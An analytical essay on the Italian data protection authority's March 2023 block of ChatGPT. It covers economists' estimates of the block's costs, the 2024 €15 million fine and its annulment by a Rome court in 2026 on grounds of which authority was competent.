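Blengino first criticized the lack of reasons for urgency, which he called "not a good start". He was right. Stanzione also did not explain why his three colleagues could not meet, even remotely, though all four were on a video call with OpenAI six days later.

Recital 129 of the GDPR strengthens the objection. It says that an authority's binding measures should be proportionate and give reasons, and that the authority should respect a person's right to be heard before a measure that adversely affects them. An emergency can justify hearing the company afterwards, but the authority has to identify the emergency. The problems Stanzione listed were already four months old. Borghi's argument shows that the violation may have been serious, but that doesn't necessarily mean the Garante had to stop it that very day.

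Vetere thought a request for clarification and a warning to the public would have been enough at first. Azzollini replied that an authority must protect people's rights before starting a dialogue with the company. Enrico Nardelli, a professor of computer science in Rome, found no formal fault with the decision, though he expected OpenAI could add the missing notice and age check in well under six months. Vetere's suggestion seems better for the notice, because a few more weeks without it would have done limited damage.

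The risk to children is the best argument for acting quickly, since a later privacy notice cannot undo a harmful conversation. But Stanzione cited no child whom ChatGPT had harmed and no estimate of how many children used it. Scudiero noted that no company had found a satisfactory way to check children's ages online, and that the methods under discussion relied on AI and on collecting still more personal data. A block keeps children out immediately, but it also keeps out every adult, and a determined teenager can get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Vetere was using a VPN to access ChatGPT on 1 April.

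### One country acting alone

Scudiero warned that, because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, the other national authorities could follow Italy's example without coordinating. He hoped that they would not, because a problem that crosses borders needs a common answer. The law professors Giusella Finocchiaro and Oreste Pollicino also warned of fragmented national action. In *La solitudine del Garante*, Mezza (2023) welcomed the order as a first real stand after 20 years of dominance by Silicon Valley platforms, but doubted that one country's authority could take on such companies alone.

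Order 112 contains no answer to this objection, but waiting for other countries could have meant a long delay. Complaints about Meta's legal basis for advertising on Facebook and Instagram, filed when the GDPR took effect in May 2018, took more than four years to decide under the one-stop shop. The feared series of national bans did not happen, but for a month people in Italy were locked out of a service that people in France could use.

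### What the month without ChatGPT cost

The block gave economists an unusual chance to study ChatGPT, because a whole country lost access at once for reasons unrelated to its economy. They mostly used difference-in-differences. If Italian programmers' output fell by 5% while French programmers' output rose by 1%, they would attribute a fall of about 6 percentage points to the block, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

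*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 20 April 2023) provided the first estimate of the block's effect. It compared about 1,800 Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with about 6,400 in Austria and France. Among users affiliated with an organisation, the chance of publishing a software release fell by about half on the first two working days of the block, but the effect then disappeared. There was no significant change in three broader measures of activity, or among users without an affiliation. Releases are also rare, with a probability of only 2.4% per user per day, so saying that "output fell by half" overstates the result.

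They attributed the quick recovery to the spread of workarounds. Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day, and by an average of 21 points over the week. The use of Tor bridges, which help people evade internet blocks, rose by about a tenth.

A year later, the same economists replaced the paper with a larger one and largely reversed its conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and compared four working days before the block with four during it. It found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output, but Italian users became about a third less likely on a given day to close an issue (a reported bug or request).

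Less experienced programmers seem to have done better without ChatGPT. They were about 8% more likely to produce something on a given day, though this result is only weakly significant, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The economists suggest that beginners had been losing time because they could not tell when ChatGPT's code was faulty. However, their study measured experience only roughly, by the age of a GitHub account, and had no data on who used ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, also remained available, so Italian programmers still had some access to AI.

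Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found greater harm over a longer period. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' productivity (measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes) by 6.4% and their use of programming languages new to them by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing and discussing other people's code rose by 9.6%.

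Bonabi and colleagues found that novices gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, the opposite of what the four-day study suggests. They attribute the difference to that study's short window, since cycles of software design, testing and feedback last longer than four days. This is plausible, but over a longer window, other differences between the countries can also affect the results, such as the holiday on 25 April, which Italy and Portugal share but France does not. Both studies also count public activity on GitHub, which is only a rough measure of the software's value.

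Bertomeu and colleagues estimated that Italian firms whose work was more exposed to generative AI lost about 9% of their stock market value during the block, relative to less exposed firms. They used similar European companies in the same industries as a comparison group. Smaller and newer firms lost more, but the Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

A fall of 9% is too large to reflect a month of lost work, because a share price depends on profits over many years. The exposed firms also did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT's return. The economists suggest that the block damaged investors' confidence in those firms' long-run prospects in Italy, perhaps because of uncertainty about privacy rules. If so, they measured a reaction to expected regulation more than the value of ChatGPT. Some other shock to the same firms could also have contributed.

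The abstract of the published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on financial analysts and no longer reports the fall in share prices. Analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between buying and selling prices for shares also widened, a sign of a less efficient market.

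In WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023), Bertomeu criticised the Garante for acting without consulting the affected parties or elected officials, and called for "careful cost-benefit analyses" before regulation. The order contains no assessment of its costs, although authorities should avoid superfluous costs under recital 129 of the GDPR. But the GDPR also requires authorities to be independent, so the Garante could hardly have asked ministers for approval before enforcing the law against a particular company.

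These studies also measure only the harm from losing ChatGPT. They do not estimate the privacy benefit, such as conversations that OpenAI did not collect in April or the objection form that non-users gained at the end of the month.

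## Did the case against OpenAI hold up?

The Garante kept investigating OpenAI after ChatGPT's return. It opened a case for sanctions on 26 January 2024, and OpenAI replied in writing in March and at a hearing in April. On 2 November 2024 all four board members adopted Decision 755, which fined the company €15 million. The board kept most of the accusations in Order 112 in some form, but it greatly narrowed the most serious one and added two new ones.

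| Charge | Order 112, March 2023 | Decision 755, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No appropriate basis for training | OpenAI could not show that it had chosen one before launch; the validity of legitimate interest went to Ireland |
| Information | None for users or non-users | Upheld |
| Accuracy | Output does not always match the facts | No finding; sent to Ireland |
| Age checks | None | Upheld |
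| Children's consent (Article 8) | Breached | Dropped |
| Leak of 20 March 2023 | Not mentioned | OpenAI failed to notify the Garante |
| Information campaign | Not yet ordered | OpenAI ran it without the Garante's agreement |

### From no legal basis to no proof of one

Stanzione had written in 2023 that OpenAI had no appropriate legal basis for training. The Garante later found only that the company could not prove it had chosen one by 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT launched. OpenAI and its outside lawyers had started documenting their assessment on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February. The GDPR's accountability principle requires the controller to prove its compliance, so OpenAI could not rely on a draft finished almost three months after launch. The board left it to Ireland to decide whether legitimate interest can justify the training, because OpenAI was still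 relying on that basis.

OpenAI argued that the GDPR did not apply at launch because it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview, and that its duties began only once people in the EU discovered it and used it as a service. The board replied that the company's intention to offer a service matters, not the moment when users find it. It inferred that intention mainly from ChatGPT being online, free and easy to use. This is weak evidence, since the same is true of countless websites, and under recital 23 of the GDPR a site's mere accessibility in the EU is not enough. OpenAI's argument is much weaker for March 2023, when people in Italy were paying for subscriptions, but the board dated three of the violations to launch day.

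The board detailed the charge that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, which Order 112 had not done. OpenAI's privacy policy of March 2023 existed only in English, and new users could not read it before entering their data. OpenAI wrote in it about improving its services and conducting research, which few readers would take to mean training a language model on their chats. OpenAI pointed to a pop-up, shown since launch, warning that its trainers might review conversations, and to more than 170 posts and papers published since 2016. The pop-up gave users some of the information they needed, but the posts and papers did very little to inform non-users, who had no reason to look for them.

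The board again relied on Article 13 for people whose data came from the web, although Article 14 covers such data. OpenAI's appeal cited Article 14(5), which excuses a controller from informing people individually if this would take disproportionate effort. The controller must still protect their rights, for instance by publishing the information.

OpenAI had more success on children's consent. It argued that Article 8 applies only where a company relies on consent, whereas it relied on contract to run ChatGPT. The board dropped the charge, but argued that OpenAI could not show its contracts with teenagers were valid, because its terms required a parent's permission and it checked neither age nor permission. OpenAI replied that neither the GDPR nor Italian law requires age verification and that it had built filters against harmful output. The board's argument works for teenagers, but it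 has little to do with the danger described in Order 112, which was that young children would read unsuitable answers.

On accuracy, OpenAI said it had warned users about errors from the start, and cited a November 2023 study in which its models had the lowest error rate among the main chatbots. The board made no finding. It reasoned that any violation was still going on when Ireland became the lead authority, so Ireland had to deal with it.

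The board also drew on the work of the EDPB's ChatGPT task force, which was set up in April 2023 and reported in May 2024. According to the Garante, the task force accepted that OpenAI processes data to train a model and not necessarily to give accurate information, but users are likely to believe the answers anyway. OpenAI therefore has to explain how ChatGPT produces text and how unreliable it can be, but such warnings do not free it from the accuracy principle. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the task force offered only "preliminary views" because the national investigations were still running.

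### The leak and the campaign

For nine hours on 20 March 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. It also exposed the names, e-mail addresses and partial card details of some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. The leak affected 1.2% of the subscribers active in those hours, and 440 people in Italy may have been among them. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day and wrote to those affected on 24 March.

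Article 33 of the GDPR gives a controller 72 hours to notify the competent authority of a leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put people at risk. OpenAI notified the Irish commission within that deadline. It said it was about to set up an Irish company and had assumed Ireland would inform the other authorities. The Irish company did not legally exist until 24 March, the day after the notification. Because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, it should have notified the authority in every country where the leak affected people, including Italy. The board was right on the law, though it rated the violation as minor.

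The dispute over the information campaign was more bitter. OpenAI had to agree the content with the Garante and run the campaign by 15 May 2023. On that day OpenAI reported an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in *La Repubblica*, advertising space in that newspaper and *La Stampa*, and a page on its own website. It also offered to make an educational video with the Garante. Three days later the Garante expressed "strong opposition" because OpenAI had not consulted it.

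OpenAI then proposed messages on national radio and television. In June the Garante replied that the plans fell below its expectations and refused to let OpenAI use the authority's logo. OpenAI later called the episode a misunderstanding. It had no marketing department and only five weeks, and it thought Order 114 already set out the main points of the message. These are fair reasons for a modest campaign, but they do not explain why OpenAI failed to show the Garante a draft.

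### How the board reached €15 million

The Garante divided the fine into three parts:

- €9,000,000 for the violations on legal basis, information and age checks
- €320,000 for the failure to notify it of the leak
- €5,680,000 for the campaign.

The board treated the first three violations as linked, so under Article 83(3) their combined fine could not exceed the maximum for the most serious one, which for OpenAI was 4% of worldwide turnover. The company's 2023 turnover was about $1.03 billion (€948 million), so the ceiling was about €38 million. The total fine was about 1.58% of turnover.

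The board considered all the violations negligent. It held against OpenAI that 1.8 million people in Italy used ChatGPT each month and that the training data might cover almost anyone in the country with a trace on the web. It gave OpenAI credit for the changes the company had made since April 2023. OpenAI argued that the violations had lasted only four months and that it had received no complaints in that time. The board replied that the violations were short only because the Garante had stepped in. The board did not show how it got from these factors to the three amounts.

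The part of the fine for the campaign is hard to justify, even though disobeying an authority's order falls into the GDPR's highest tier of fines. It makes up 38% of the total and is nearly 18 times the part for the leak. The board called this violation serious partly because ChatGPT's return had depended on the campaign, but under Order 114 it depended only on the first seven demands. Cross-Border Data Forum also questions the total, which is close to the €20 million penalty for Clearview AI, a company notorious for mass biometric surveillance.

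The board also ordered OpenAI to run a second campaign, this time for six months. OpenAI could have settled the case by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it went to court instead.

### Why the court annulled the decision

In March 2025 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. On 18 March 2026 Judge Damiana Colla annulled Decision 755. She examined only one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case.

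On 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante opened its case, the Irish commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's only EU establishment and so became OpenAI's lead authority under the one-stop shop. The GDPR has no explicit rule for a company that acquires an establishment during a case, so Colla turned to Opinion 8/2019, which the EDPB adopted at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. The opinion is not binding, but she considered it an authoritative guide.

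In that opinion, the EDPB wrote that if a company creates its first EU establishment before a final decision in a case, the case passes to the new lead authority. By that rule, the Garante legitimately opened its case against OpenAI in January 2024, but should have sent it to Dublin in February instead of fining the company in November.

The Garante distinguished completed violations from continuing ones and argued that it had to send Ireland only the continuing ones, which it had done. OpenAI's deadline for reporting the leak, for example, had passed in March 2023, so that violation was over before Ireland had any role, while false statements about people were still appearing in 2024. The Garante relied on a paragraph in which the EDPB described its opinion as concerned "mainly" with continuing violations.

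Colla found no legal basis for this distinction. She reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only" and that the EDPB was describing where the problem arises most often. She also objected on practical grounds that if competence depended on the type of violation, a court would have to study the merits to find out who was allowed to judge them, and one case could be split between several authorities.

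Decision 755 gives her objection some force. The board classified the violations on legal basis, information and age checks as completed on 30 November 2022, but described them as lasting until 30 March 2023 when it assessed how serious they were. If the Garante could not date the violations consistently, a company could hardly be expected to use those dates to work out which authority regulated it.

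The Garante also argued that the law in force at the time of an act governs that act. Colla replied that the law had stayed the same and only the facts had changed. She noted that other national authorities had passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland, and found that no exception to the one-stop shop applied.

Her last argument was her weakest. She said that, under two rulings of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, the Garante can impose a sanction only if there is a company or a stable organisation in Italy. OpenAI had neither. Taken literally, this would have barred the Garante from fining OpenAI even before Ireland became involved, which is hard to reconcile with her view that the Garante had legitimately opened the case.

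OpenAI had asked the court to annul the fine and the second campaign. Colla annulled the whole decision, including the declaration that OpenAI's processing was unlawful. Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), a note by a law firm that lists OpenAI as a client, presents this as a landmark victory. The victory was complete in its effect, but Colla did not find that OpenAI had obeyed the law. She did not examine the other nine grounds, on matters such as the legal basis and the size of the fine. The case did not cover Order 112, which appears in the judgment only as background.

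### Can anyone still judge ChatGPT's launch?

In *Establish, Then Escape* (2026), the legal scholar Theodore Christakis and the lawyer Giulio Monga criticised the ruling because, in their view, Colla explained how the Garante lost its competence but not how Ireland could have gained it. The Irish commission's power comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which did not exist when the conduct took place. If they are right, there may be no authority in Europe that can punish what OpenAI did in those first months.

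The EDPB evidently expected otherwise. It wrote that a transferred case continues before the new lead authority, which can use the evidence already collected. That makes sense only if the new authority can rule on earlier conduct. But an EDPB opinion cannot give Ireland a power that the GDPR does not. Christakis and Monga suggest that the Court of Justice of the European Union may have to settle the point, and it seems the right court for that.

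The Garante's distinction also had more support than the judgment suggests. In the paragraph containing the word "mainly", the EDPB also said that a change of establishment matters only if the violations extend over some time. This fits the Garante's reading at least as well as Colla's. Similarly, the task force said in a footnote to its report, quoted by Cross-Border Data Forum, that pending cases on violations of a "continuing or continuous nature" should go to the lead authority.

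The case for the ruling is mostly practical. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), an analysis by an Italian law firm, emphasises that the test is now whether an authority had made its final decision by the date the company's establishment gained recognition. Companies and authorities can apply that test without first arguing about the violations. It also prevents two authorities from both claiming the same case. On competence alone, Colla's rule is more workable.

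But a company can benefit from delay. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) describes how another company could launch across Europe without an establishment, wait through the early orders, and then open a subsidiary in a country of its choice before any authority reaches a final decision. The subsidiary would have to be a genuine establishment, not just a mailing address. Colla did not find that OpenAI had planned its move to Ireland for this purpose.

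The Garante can challenge the judgment before the Court of Cassation. In March it said it would wait for the full reasons, which became public on 28 May. There is no public sign of an appeal so far. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case, *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026), ends with the annulment on 18 March.

ADVANT Nctm presumes that Ireland will now take up the charges, but the judgment sets no deadline for a decision. As of March 2026, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. The Irish commission has a reputation for slowness. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports the campaign group noyb's claim that big technology firms have paid only 0.6% of the commission's fines against them, though many of those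 fines are under appeal. But the commission can act quickly. In August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts, and within weeks X agreed to stop.

### Could Italy do it again?

The Garante could no longer act against OpenAI as it did in March 2023, because Ireland's data protection authority is now the lead authority for the company. It would have to use Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets any authority concerned adopt a temporary measure without going through the lead authority, in exceptional circumstances and if it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. The measure would apply only in Italy and for at most three months. The Garante would have to send its reasons immediately to the other authorities concerned, the EDPB and the European Commission. If it wanted a lasting measure, it could ask the EDPB for an urgent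 opinion or a binding decision.

Article 66's three-month limit would not have been a problem in 2023, since ChatGPT was back in four weeks. Order 112's reasoning would have fallen short, because it did not explain why problems that had existed since November 2022 could not wait. The order also had no end date. An identical order today would probably fail under Article 66, but one based on a fresh leak or on documented harm to children might stand.

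Companies with no establishment in the EU are as exposed to the Garante's orders as OpenAI was. In January 2025 the Garante limited the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a chatbot that had gained millions of downloads within days. The limitation was still in force in March 2026. Later in 2025, according to its *Relazione sull'attività 2025*, the Garante issued a similar order against a company in the British Virgin Islands that runs Clothoff, an app for making fake nude pictures of real people.

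About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek. Christakis and Monga apply the Rome ruling to a hypothetical in which DeepSeek gains recognition for an EU establishment a month before one of those authorities fines it. That fine would be invalid, as would every other fine still in preparation. The Garante's existing limitation on DeepSeek might well survive, because under Opinion 8/2019 an authority's earlier acts stay valid when a case moves to another authority. An authority in Italy's position can therefore still stop a foreign chatbot quickly, but it has to finish its case before the company establishes itself in another EU country.
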